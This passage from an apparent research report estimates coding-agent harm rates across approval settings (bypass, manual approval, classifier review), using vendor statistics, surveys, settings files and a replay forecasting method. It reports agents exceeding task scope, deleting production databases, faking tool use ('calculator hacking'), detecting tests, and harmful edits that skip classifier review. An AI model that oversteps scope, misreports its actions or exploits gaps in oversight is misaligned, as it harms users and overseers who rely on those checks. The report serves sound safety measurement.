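| 49.5% have a shell allow-rule (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Active command-line users of Claude Code | Harm per user, if testers measure it with and without rules | Sessions, unless users with and without rules run equally many |
| 97% of prompts approved, 39% of plans rejected (Anthropic) | Published August 2026 | Prompts and plans in Claude Code | Nothing directly | Harmful actions, so it can't replace a pass-through fraction |
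| 13.4% start with trust-all-tools (Giri and Raina) | One week, published November 2026 | Interactive command-line sessions in Kiro | Harm per session in bypass mode in that product | Kiro's desktop and web versions, or other vendors' products |
| 15.8% of tool calls prompt, 97.1% approved (Giri and Raina) | The same week | Tool calls and prompts in Kiro | The number of decisions users face | Harmful actions, which probably prompt more often than average |
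| Majority of tokens under Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | April 2026 | Codex Desktop use within OpenAI | Harm per token among OpenAI's staff, as a lower limit of 50% | Sessions, users or customers |
| 720 of 10,000 actions leave the product sandbox (Trębacz and colleagues) | April 2026 | Illustrative snapshot of actions within OpenAI | The approximate share of actions that get a review | Harmful actions, or sessions under any setting |
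| 73% with a human involved, 80% with a safeguard (Anthropic) | Published February 2026 | Tool calls on Anthropic's API | A rough ceiling on human oversight per action | Manual approval, or anything per session |

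## How well vendor figures represent real use

Anthropic's 25% and Kiro's 13.4% may be accurate for the sessions each company counted. An analyst who uses them as weights for a wider population assumes that the uncounted sessions are similar.

### Sessions the figures leave out

Each bypass share covers interactive sessions in only one product, but most developers use more than one. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 91% used at least two coding agents and 74% at least three. A developer might run Claude Code in bypass mode on a hobby project and manually approve every command in Copilot at work, and each vendor would see only how its own product was used.

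The share of users in each approval mode in one product is also a poor guide to the share in another, because default settings differ. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes OpenCode as permissive by default. Inside the project, OpenCode runs actions without asking, with a few exceptions such as reading `.env` files, which often contain passwords. Until August 2026, a new user who never opened the settings would have worked under manual approval in Claude Code, but under something closer to bypass mode in OpenCode.

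The 25% leaves out unattended runs, which could change the overall share a great deal. Suppose they make up 30% of all sessions. The overall bypass share would then be 17.5% if none of them used bypass mode and 47.5% if all of them did. With nobody there to answer prompts, an agent can run in bypass mode, but it can also run with its approval requests refused. OpenCode automatically rejects every approval request in unattended runs, and Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode does much the same.

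Agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models have no published approval shares. Anthropic sees their tool calls but can't reliably link them into sessions, and it can't separate real work from tests. Several of the riskiest groups of actions in its February study looked like security evaluations, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered had gone through.

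### What a session's starting mode misses

Claude Code users can change mode during a session with a keystroke. According to Soldani, bypass mode is available only if the user enabled it at launch or in their settings. Most sessions that start under manual approval therefore can't switch to bypass mode, though any bypass session can switch to manual approval. The exception is the launch flag `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, which makes bypass mode available without starting in it. The 25% figure would leave out anyone who used that flag and switched to bypass mode later.

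Benchmark runs normally stay in bypass mode from start to finish, but users can leave it partway through a session. If 25% of user sessions start in bypass mode, and users leave it in a fifth of those before the agent attempts anything risky, the right weight for the benchmark's harm rate is 20%, not 25%.

Broad allow-rules also remove prompts from sessions that count as manual approval. Counting these sessions as manual is a serious error only if users would have read the missing prompts. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so removing every prompt would raise the pass-through fraction only from 0.86 to 1. If the fraction started at 0.40, as in the experiment on email, travel and banking, it would rise by 0.60.

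The approval setting makes no difference in sessions where the agent calls no tools. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's records of Codex use in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) and found that 60.3% of turns in one week of June used an external tool. The other 40% or so had no tool call to approve. A session made up entirely of such turns still counts toward a setting's share, although it offers almost no opportunity for harm.

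The product can record a starting mode directly, but the estimate that 73% of calls on Anthropic's API have a human involved depends on Claude's labels, which mostly err by overstating human involvement. If one in ten of the calls labeled as having a human involved had none, the true share would be 66%. If one in four had none, it would be 55%.

Anthropic could measure this error by running the same classifier on Claude Code sessions and comparing the labels with recorded approvals. It did a similar check for its June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, where automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions the model had labeled as creating or modifying code.

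### One week's work in four units

Suppose two developers use the same agent for a week. One runs nine short sessions under manual approval, each with 10 actions at 1,000 tokens per action. The other leaves one session running overnight in bypass mode, with 210 actions at 3,000 tokens each.

| Unit | Manual approval | Bypass mode | Bypass share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Sessions | 9 | 1 | 10% |
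| Actions | 90 | 210 | 70% |
| Tokens | 90,000 | 630,000 | 87.5% |

All four shares are correct, but only the 10% share is suitable for weighting a per-session harm rate. With the invented harm rates used earlier (10% in bypass mode and 4% under manual approval), the reweighted estimate is 4.6%. Using the token share instead would give 9.25%.

OpenAI's data show how much a per-user average can differ from a share of total tokens. Johnston and colleagues found that the average engineer at OpenAI's business customers produced 26.8% of their output tokens in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the engineers' tokens combined. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Many of these people didn't use Codex at all, while those who did generated far more text. These figures compare products rather than approval settings, but heavy users could skew token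 shares for approval settings just as much, since people who leave agents running for hours have the most reason to avoid approval prompts.

Anthropic drew its API sample from individual tool calls and acknowledges that this overrepresents agents that make many calls in a row. On average, a job with 200 calls contributes 100 times as many calls to the sample as a job with two.

### Why vendors' own staff are a poor stand-in

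Some of the most detailed figures on classifier review come from staff use at OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Johnston and colleagues' June 2026 comparison of three groups of Codex users gives an idea of how unusual such staff can be.

| Measure | Individual accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
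| Codex's share of output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Nearly 29% of the OpenAI staff ran five or more agents at once at some point in that week. A person supervising five agents would get approval prompts from all of them, and so has a stronger reason to use a classifier or skip approval. Johnston and colleagues didn't compare approval settings, but the groups differ in habits that probably influence which setting people choose.

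Working conditions explain much of the difference. OpenAI places no limit on how much its employees use AI, and they share tips and attend training sessions. Johnston and colleagues state that this usage is "not representative of the typical organization today". According to OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work*, 95% of active users inside OpenAI use plugins each week, compared with 21% at its most advanced customers, which it calls frontier firms, and 9% at typical firms.

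Staff data may be more useful for forecasting. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's usage in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of its business customers in mid-2026. But the pace of change varied. In functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month, during a company-wide push to adopt it. A company without such a push might take far longer, and its managers might also forbid some settings that OpenAI's staff can use.

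### What vendors gain from the figures

Several of the figures come from announcements of a replacement for manual approval. Anthropic published the 25% bypass share and the 97% approval rate in the post that made auto mode the default. Kiro's 13.4% appeared in the launch post for its own classifier review, and OpenAI's token share came from a paper about Auto-review. A large bypass share and a high approval rate both support the case that manual approval isn't working. Anthropic also argues in its post that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models for long-running work unattended for hours, so the company stands to gain if customers accept the case against manual approval.

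The main risk is that vendors publish figures selectively. Anthropic's 62% combines people who had ever used bypass mode with people who had ever clicked "don't ask again", which sounds more alarming than either group might alone. Anthropic didn't publish how sessions outside bypass mode were split among the other settings, although it presumably had the data. Readers also can't check whether Kiro's one-week sample was typical.

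Anthropic's February study came out five weeks before auto mode and lists its limitations at length. But it also advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, and such a requirement would affect the company's interests. The Next Web raised a similar concern about the Codex study, because all its statistics come from a company with a financial incentive to promote the product.

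Only vendors can see whole sessions across a product's entire user base. Outside researchers depend on volunteers who share their logs or describe their habits. Vendors have also published caveats that weaken their own findings. Anthropic described its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, and OpenAI warned readers not to generalize from its staff. Both companies published their classifier prompts, so other researchers can at least see what the models were asked to judge.

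It seems reasonable to trust the counts but to assume that vendors chose the ones that helped their case. If they favored high bypass shares, estimates based on those shares will overstate harm. Anthropic may now have the opposite incentive, since a low bypass share would suggest that its new default is working.

### Two surveys of developers

Surveys avoid the vendors' incentives, but they depend on what volunteers remember and are willing to admit. Wu and colleagues recruited developers in August and September through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and the paid-survey platform Prolific, and published their results in November 2026. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and suspiciously fast responses. The speed cutoff alone removed 251. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining respondents lived in the United States, and the researchers did not aim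 for a representative sample.

Respondents reported how often they approved each of seven types of agent action "without close review". For individual types, the share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, and 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type. If people's answers for different types were unrelated, that figure would have been at least 81%, because every type had a share of 21% or more. The lower figure suggests that the same people tend to approve several types without looking closely.

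The 64% is a share of developers, so it can't replace the share of dangerous commands that users approve. The survey also had no question about allow-rules. Developers who had saved rules for routine commands would have answered only about the remaining prompts. Wu and colleagues add that a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar and low-risk.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and based a survey on their answers. The 115 respondents were unpaid volunteers recruited through industry contacts, social media and referrals, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil. Only 107 answered the questions about permissions, because the survey ended early for anyone who hadn't noticed agents asking for permission. People who always use bypass mode are more likely to have been excluded for this reason.

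Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. These groups can overlap, and users outside the 47.7% weren't necessarily careless. When describing their attention to permissions more generally, 70.1% said they paid close attention. The share of users who reported being careful therefore varies by 22 points within one survey, depending on the wording.

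People who believe they read commands carefully may still miss a dangerous one. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, although they were different people from the survey respondents and in a different situation. Among the respondents, 33.6% admitted they had become careless, and Salerno and colleagues expect that respondents underreport this.

Neither survey measured how many sessions people run under each setting. The closest result is that 22.4% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask every time. This is a share of volunteers who already see prompts, so it can't be used to weight sandbox results. The surveys do provide independent support for the vendors' claim that many approvals get little attention.

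### Settings files in public repositories

Public code repositories offer another outside check, since some developers upload their agent settings with their code. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 local settings files for Claude Code from GitHub. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% allowed any JavaScript command run through Node.js, and 19.7% allowed every `git push`, including those that delete remote branches. Only 1.1% of the files contained any rule forbidding an action.

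These files come from an unusual group of projects because, as UpGuard acknowledges, developers normally keep local settings out of shared repositories. Lakera, another security company, reports in *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* that it found such a file in only 428 of about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The GitHub sample also misses private company repositories, people who have never saved a local setting, and rules that users store for all their projects.

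Bypass mode is the most important omission. Soldani explains that Claude Code ignores a project file that tries to turn on bypass mode and starts the session under manual approval instead. Counting project files therefore can't show how common bypass mode is, however many files researchers collect.

The choice of files can also change the result greatly. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 10,008 public repositories with agent configuration files of various kinds and found permission declarations in fewer than 1% of them. UpGuard found many more because it started with files that exist largely to store permissions.

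UpGuard describes the 4,101 settings files that allow any `rm` command, which deletes files, as 4,101 users, but one person can have a settings file in each of several projects. If someone has three projects, each with a 15% chance of containing an interpreter rule, the chance that at least one does is 39%. UpGuard's per-file figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that 43% of users have such a rule, but they don't confirm it.

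Developers also write limits in plain language, which a count of settings would miss. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, where developers leave instructions for Claude Code. A model identified 870 security rules, of which only about 4% to 16% matched a built-in control. "Never commit secrets or tokens", for example, has no matching control because the permission system can't inspect a commit for secrets. Developers with no rule in their settings may still have told the agent what to avoid, and agents in OverEager-Bench overstepped less often when the request stated its limits.

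This sample isn't random either. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, ranked by relevance, and Yan excluded very short files and those mostly in other languages. Public files are good evidence that people save broad rules and write limits the product can't enforce, but they can't show how common these practices are among all users.

### What a vendor would need to publish

For its shares to serve as weights, a vendor would have to publish at least the following for each product:

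- the number of sessions that started under each setting, including every setting and counting unattended runs separately
- the dates and product versions covered, and any accounts left out, such as staff, business customers or people who opted out of data collection
- what counts as a session, and how many sessions switched from each setting to each other one
- the share of actions under manual approval that brought up a prompt, and the share that ran because of an allow-rule
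- the number of users and the average number of actions per session under each setting

The number of users matters because sessions from the same person tend to use the same setting. A bypass share estimated from 10,000 sessions by 200 people would be much less certain than one estimated from 10,000 independent sessions. The average number of actions per session would help testers choose runs of realistic length and let analysts convert between shares of sessions and shares of actions.

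None of this requires anyone to read users' code or conversations. A product already checks its current setting to decide whether to show an approval prompt, so the vendor could count settings without using a model to interpret sessions. Kiro's post comes closest to meeting the list, but it lacks the sample's date, the number of sessions and a clear statement of whose sessions they were. Anthropic's post would need to break down the other 75% of sessions and give dates for the bypass share.

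If the mix of tasks differs between settings, the vendor would also have to break down each setting's sessions by type of task.

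## Evidence from deployed sessions on risk and approval

No vendor has published a breakdown of tasks by approval setting, so analysts have to infer from other evidence whether people skip approval mainly on safe or risky work. Reweighting depends more on this than on any other assumption. In the earlier invented example, with the same usage shares, the estimate was 4.3% if a quarter of bypass sessions involved risky tasks and 7.3% if three quarters did.

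### Skipping approval where mistakes are cheap

People may turn off approval mainly where the agent can't do much damage. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 82.2% were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Three of the 18 interviewees paid less attention to prompts when the agent's environment limited what it could reach. These answers are about individual requests, so they don't show that the same people use bypass mode only in containers.

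Some products combine isolation with skipped permission prompts. Docker, a maker of container software, offers an isolated environment for coding agents, and its *Claude Code* page gives the default startup command as `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions`. An interactive session started this way fits Anthropic's description of a bypass session, even though the agent can't reach most of the user's machine.

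Neither Anthropic nor Docker appears to have published how many bypass sessions run in containers, which could change the estimate a lot. For example, if half of them do and the containers prevent 80% of the harm the agent would otherwise cause, the invented 10% rate in bypass mode falls to 6%, and the reweighted estimate falls from 5.8% to 4.6%.

For some kinds of harm, 80% would be far too generous. In the development containers Anthropic documents, commands run inside the container, but edits to project files appear in the user's local repository. An agent that rewrites the wrong configuration file therefore does the same damage as it would outside the container. A container also doesn't protect a remote branch if the agent has network access and the credentials to delete it.

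### Skipping approval where checking is impractical

The opposite pattern is also plausible, because people may stop checking when a job is too long to supervise step by step. Anthropic's API data fits this pattern: humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The share of calls with no human involved was therefore about two and a half times as high on the highly complex tasks.

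Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who skip approval more often in Claude Code. It can't separate these explanations because it can't measure users' experience on the API. Under either one, complex tasks would run without approval more often.

Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, though. An agent can write a compiler, one of Anthropic's examples of a complex task, without touching anything valuable, while a one-line edit to a production setting could take a website down. Another example is finding previously unknown security flaws. Some of that work is probably security testing with no human involved and no real victim, which would exaggerate the gradient.

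Anthropic also had Claude score tool calls for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores within clusters of similar actions. Few clusters scored high on both. Routine monitoring of system health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The riskiest cluster Anthropic lists, planting disguised back doors that steal access keys, averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, but the company believes many clusters like this are evaluations. The API data are therefore decent evidence that people supervise complex work less, but only weak evidence that the same is true of dangerous work.

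*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who turned off approvals because routine confirmations interrupted their work. Their development environments also held credentials that could reach production databases. Two of the agents issued commands to delete production tables. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so nobody lost any data. This single anonymized case can't show how common it is for developers to turn off approvals when agents can reach production.

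### Habit and hidden hazards

Both patterns rest on the assumption that people match the approval setting to the job. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that they may do so less than expected. Across 11 activities, such as testing and planning, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error, but it could also reflect developers adjusting autonomy to the activity in different ways.

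Developers who granted more autonomy didn't report more safeguards. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard and found no significant link in any of them. A sample of 203 could easily miss a weak link, but if people who skip approval usually limited what their agents could reach, the tests would probably have shown some sign of it. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failure could cause physical or medical harm, also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

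If the approval setting is mostly a personal habit, the tasks in bypass sessions are whatever the people with that habit work on. Those tasks could be riskier or safer than average, and a survey of autonomy ratings can't show which.

Even people who try to keep approval on for risky tasks may not recognize which ones are risky. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 72 incidents in which agents caused real-world harm. In 62 of them, there was no attacker, and the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. According to the report on the incident, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site.

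Wang and colleagues rebuilt this incident offline in two versions, one where the project's tests used the production database and one where they used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 sessions with the second. Across 108 such replications, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the hazard was present and in at most 1% when it wasn't.

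In both versions of the Replit case, the user asked the agent to fix a bug, and a developer who skips approval on routine bug fixes would have skipped it both times. Reserving bypass mode for tasks that look easy may therefore reduce risk much less than moving those tasks to a machine that can't reach production. For the same reason, a table of sessions by setting and task type might leave out most of the difference in risk between settings. Because the incidents come from public reports, they can't be used to estimate how many ordinary sessions contain a hazard like this.

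### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Harm rates from real sessions under each setting would make much of this inference unnecessary. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides part of what is needed. It analyzes 20,574 publicly logged sessions and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. In 10.2% of these episodes, or about eight per 100 sessions, the agent had gone beyond the stated scope. Of all the episodes, 90.5% took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage.

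Tang and colleagues compared sessions in code editors with sessions on the command line. They did not compare approval settings, and their method would be poorly suited to doing so because it counts an episode only if the developer objects in the chat. A developer who has turned off approval and stepped away has less chance to notice a problem.

Anthropic has published a comparison of Claude Code sessions under manual approval and auto mode. It had a model regrade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using two scales from 0 to 10. The severity scale ran from a reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file (0), through production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database (7), to irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code (10). The other scale measured how explicitly the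 user had asked for the action, which let Anthropic set aside harm that users had requested.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher under manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The first percentage is about 2.6 times the second, but both are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Let $\phi_m$ be the share of sessions under setting $m$ that the pipeline flags, and $g_m$ the share of those that contain serious harm. If the pipeline catches every seriously harmful session, the harm rate per session is $\phi_m g_m$, and the two settings compare as

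$$\frac{\phi_{\text{manual}}\, g_{\text{manual}}}{\phi_{\text{auto}}\, g_{\text{auto}}} = 2.6 \times \frac{\phi_{\text{manual}}}{\phi_{\text{auto}}}$$

Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates. Suppose that, in every 100,000 sessions under each setting, 63 contain serious harm, and that the pipeline flags 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions. The shares of flagged sessions with serious harm are then 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two settings are equally safe. If the pipeline instead flagged manual sessions twice as often as auto mode sessions, the same shares would mean that serious harm was more than five times as common in manual sessions.

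Flagging rates could well differ between auto mode and manual sessions. Auto mode lets agents work for longer, and a longer session contains more actions that might trigger a flag. If the pipeline flags attempts at dangerous commands, it will also count sessions in which auto mode blocked the command and prevented the harm. On the other hand, it might flag manual sessions more often because manual approval prevents less damage. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag.

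The missing rates also make it impossible to calculate how common serious harm is. The 6.3% corresponds to 63 seriously harmful sessions per million if the pipeline flags one manual session in 1,000, and to 630 if it flags one in 100. Any harm that the pipeline misses would add to these figures.

Users also chose their own settings. Auto mode didn't become available to all Claude Code users until July, so the auto mode sessions came from early adopters, who may have had different work or habits. Anthropic used only accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis, which probably leaves out many companies with confidential code. Anthropic doesn't report how many flagged sessions it graded, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

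The result points in the same direction as Anthropic's experiment on 1,053 testers, where manual approval let through nearly eight times as many planted commands as auto mode. The ratio may be smaller in real sessions because auto mode users gave their agents riskier work, because real harm is harder for the classifier to detect than planted commands, or because flagging rates differed.

The comparison is some evidence that classifier review prevents more harm than manual approval in real use. Anthropic gives no figure for bypass mode, so the comparison can't show whether sessions without any approval carry different risks from the rest.

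### Replaying real usage with a new model

OpenAI published a rival method in July 2026 that needs no usage shares. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real conversations with an unreleased model and count how often it misbehaves. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
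2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior, and use its frequency in the sample as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Because the conversations are real, each kind of request appears about as often as it does in use. The forecast therefore already includes exposure, whereas a reweighted sandbox estimate needs a separate figure for it.

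Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as inventing the results of tools and producing hateful content. Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused misbehavior before, cover only some of the categories. In those categories, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

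The method did less well against the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

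Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real product. Williams and colleagues isolated this source of error by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should reproduce its real rates. They estimate that without these differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using conversations from an older model caused less error.

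The environment is harder to reproduce for coding agents, because their actions depend on files, servers and credentials outside the conversation. The ChatGPT forecasts excluded Codex and API traffic. In a separate test, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI staff and had a second model simulate the output of each tool call. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only network services.

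Another model then had to pick the real version from pairs of real and simulated work. It wrongly picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. Without the extra resources, it made this mistake only 11.6% of the time. Replaying sessions with the model that originally produced them also gave misbehavior rates similar to the real ones. These results are promising, but OpenAI's staff are unusual users, and the checks against real use after release come from chat.

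One advantage of replay over sandbox tests is that models are less likely to recognize it as a test. A detector model labeled 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from each group of conventional evaluations, including runs from agentic coding benchmarks.

Williams and colleagues don't discuss approval settings. A random sample of Codex sessions would include each setting in proportion to its use, along with the tasks people use it for. But a replay shows only what the model tries to do. Whether a dangerous command runs depends on the user's answer to an approval prompt, which the replay doesn't have, or on a classifier, which the simulation would have to include. The method also regenerates only one response, so it can't show what an agent does after the user refuses and replies.

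A vendor could fill this gap by recording the setting of each replayed session. Let $a_m$ be the share of replayed responses from setting $m$ in which the agent attempts a harmful action, $w_m$ that setting's share of all responses, and $f_m$ its pass-through fraction. If each such response contains one harmful action, the harm rate per response is

$$\sum_m w_m\, a_m f_m$$

Unlike a harm rate from a benchmark, $a_m$ would reflect the work people actually do under each setting. Very rare harm would still be hard to measure. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of a million.

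### Separating the setting from the task

A vendor could measure the effect of an approval setting by assigning it at random. Putting unsuspecting users into bypass mode would be irresponsible, but the vendor could randomly start new accounts in either manual approval or auto mode. It would then compare harm across all sessions from the two groups, including sessions in which users had switched modes. It could also offer auto mode to a random half of users who normally use bypass mode.

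Anthropic has data from a rougher version of this experiment. When auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in mid-August 2026, Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare how harm changed in the two groups over the following weeks. Constant differences between the groups would cancel out, but the result would be wrong if harm was already rising or falling faster in one group.

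Such studies need many sessions. With 5% exposure and the invented rates used earlier, harm would occur in 0.5% of bypass sessions and 0.2% of manual ones. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 6,100 independent sessions per setting. If serious harm is a hundred times rarer, it requires about 610,000 per setting. Outside researchers would struggle to collect that many, but Anthropic used 500,000 Claude Code sessions for one chart in its February study.

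To learn whether people bring riskier work to bypass mode, researchers could take tasks from real bypass and manual sessions, run them all in a sandbox with approval off, and compare the harm rates. Random assignment alone wouldn't show this. If the agent did harm in 5% of the bypass tasks and 10% of the manual tasks, people would be skipping approval on safer work. The sandbox would have to reproduce whatever the agent could reach in the original session, including any shared database, because the wording of the request may not reveal the danger.

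Researchers could also compare harm under different approval settings on closely matched tasks. Matching only by type of activity would leave large differences, because Wu and colleagues' autonomy ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. The best comparisons would come from the same developer doing similar work in the same repository under different settings. Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat is a possible starting point because it includes full records of tool calls and code changes, but researchers would also need each session's approval setting.

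Researchers could make the matching exact by adapting Wang and colleagues' paired replications, running each task with and without its hazard under every approval setting and then checking the files and databases for damage. In the original replications, none of the five models caused harm when the user had to confirm actions. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a realistic version would need real people to answer the approval prompts.

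## Estimates from the published figures

Nobody appears to have published a reweighted estimate for a coding agent, although the inputs for a rough one now exist. The illustrative calculations below combine studies that tested different commands on different people, so they are more useful for showing which inputs matter than for estimating a harm rate.

The simplest version has two settings and expresses harm as a fraction of the sandbox rate with approval off. Let $w$ be bypass mode's share of sessions and $p$ the pass-through fraction under manual approval. If all other sessions use manual approval and the tasks are the same, the fraction is

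$$R = w + (1-w)\,p$$

### Bypass mode and manual approval

Anthropic's August figure gives a bypass share of 25%. Its February curve gives 20% for new users and over 40% for experienced ones, assuming that nothing checked the agent's actions under full auto-approve. The estimate of $p$ is 0.864 from the testers' approvals of planted commands and 0.403 from Yan's participants under manual approval. A value of 0 represents a user who refuses every harmful action.

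| Bypass share | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.403$ | $p = 0.864$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

With a 25% bypass share and the testers' approval rate, for example, the calculation is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.864 = 0.898$. If developers at work are as inattentive as the testers, approval prompts prevented only about a tenth of the harm before auto mode became the default, and a test with approval off would have been nearly right for Claude Code's users as a whole. If users had refused every harmful action, the same test would have overstated harm by a factor of four.

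Doubling the bypass share from 20% to 40% doubles the estimate if approval stops every harmful action. Bypassing approval adds less harm when approval stops fewer harmful actions, so the estimate rises by 23% if people approve 40.3% of them and by only about 3% if they approve 86.4%.

Even 3% may be too high. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. If the people who switch to bypass mode were already approving everything, their switch adds no harm, and $p$ falls among the people who stay on manual approval.

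Fatigue has a larger effect than that. At a 25% bypass share, the estimate is 0.87 using the testers' answers from early in a session and 0.96 using their answers after 50 or more prompts.

Incident reports offer a rough check on $p$, because the proportion of harm that happens in bypass mode, $w/R$, depends on $p$. At a 25% bypass share, that proportion is 100% if approval stops everything, 45% if $p$ is 0.403 and 28% if $p$ is 0.864. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and 80 (also 28%) involved actions that ran under auto-approval.

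The match is probably luck, because people choose which incidents to report, and a report that didn't mention the approval setting presumably wouldn't count among the 80. But a vendor that recorded the setting for every incident could use the same calculation to estimate $p$ from real work. The reports also suggest that even careful users can't get $p$ down to 0. In 31 of them, the approval prompt didn't make the effect on files clear. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

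### Adding classifier review

Many Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, but Anthropic hasn't published how many. Suppose that 25% of sessions use bypass mode, 10% manual approval and 65% classifier review. These shares are invented, apart from keeping the bypass share at its earlier level. If $c$ is the classifier's pass-through fraction, then

$$R = 0.25 + 0.10 \times 0.864 + 0.65\,c$$

| Evidence for the classifier's fraction | $c$ | $R$ |
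|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 52 real overeager actions at Anthropic | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Serious harm in flagged sessions | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The 0.33 is the manual fraction, 0.864, multiplied by 2.4/6.3, which is the rate of serious harm in flagged auto mode sessions divided by the rate in flagged manual sessions. This assumes that Anthropic's pipeline flagged the same share of sessions under both settings.

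When the classifier misses 11%, the quarter of sessions in bypass mode account for 61% of the harm, so bypass mode's usage share again affects the estimate noticeably. Moving half of those sessions to auto mode would lower the estimate from 0.41 to 0.30. If the classifier misses 81%, the same move would lower it only from 0.86 to 0.84.

The estimate of 0.86 combines the testers' answers to clearly dangerous commands with the miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous requests. This mismatch has little effect because only 10% of sessions are under manual approval. The estimate stays between 0.78 and 0.88 no matter how often developers would approve unsafe actions on ambiguous requests.

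A bigger problem is that some harmful actions never reach the classifier. Of the 142 unsafe actions in Ji and colleagues' test, 51 (36%) were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. The classifier missed 64 of the other 91, or 70%. If it had caught 89% of the actions it reviewed, as it did with the planted commands, but the same 36% had skipped review, the pass-through fraction would be $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.11 = 0.43$, and $R$ would be 0.62 instead of 0.41.

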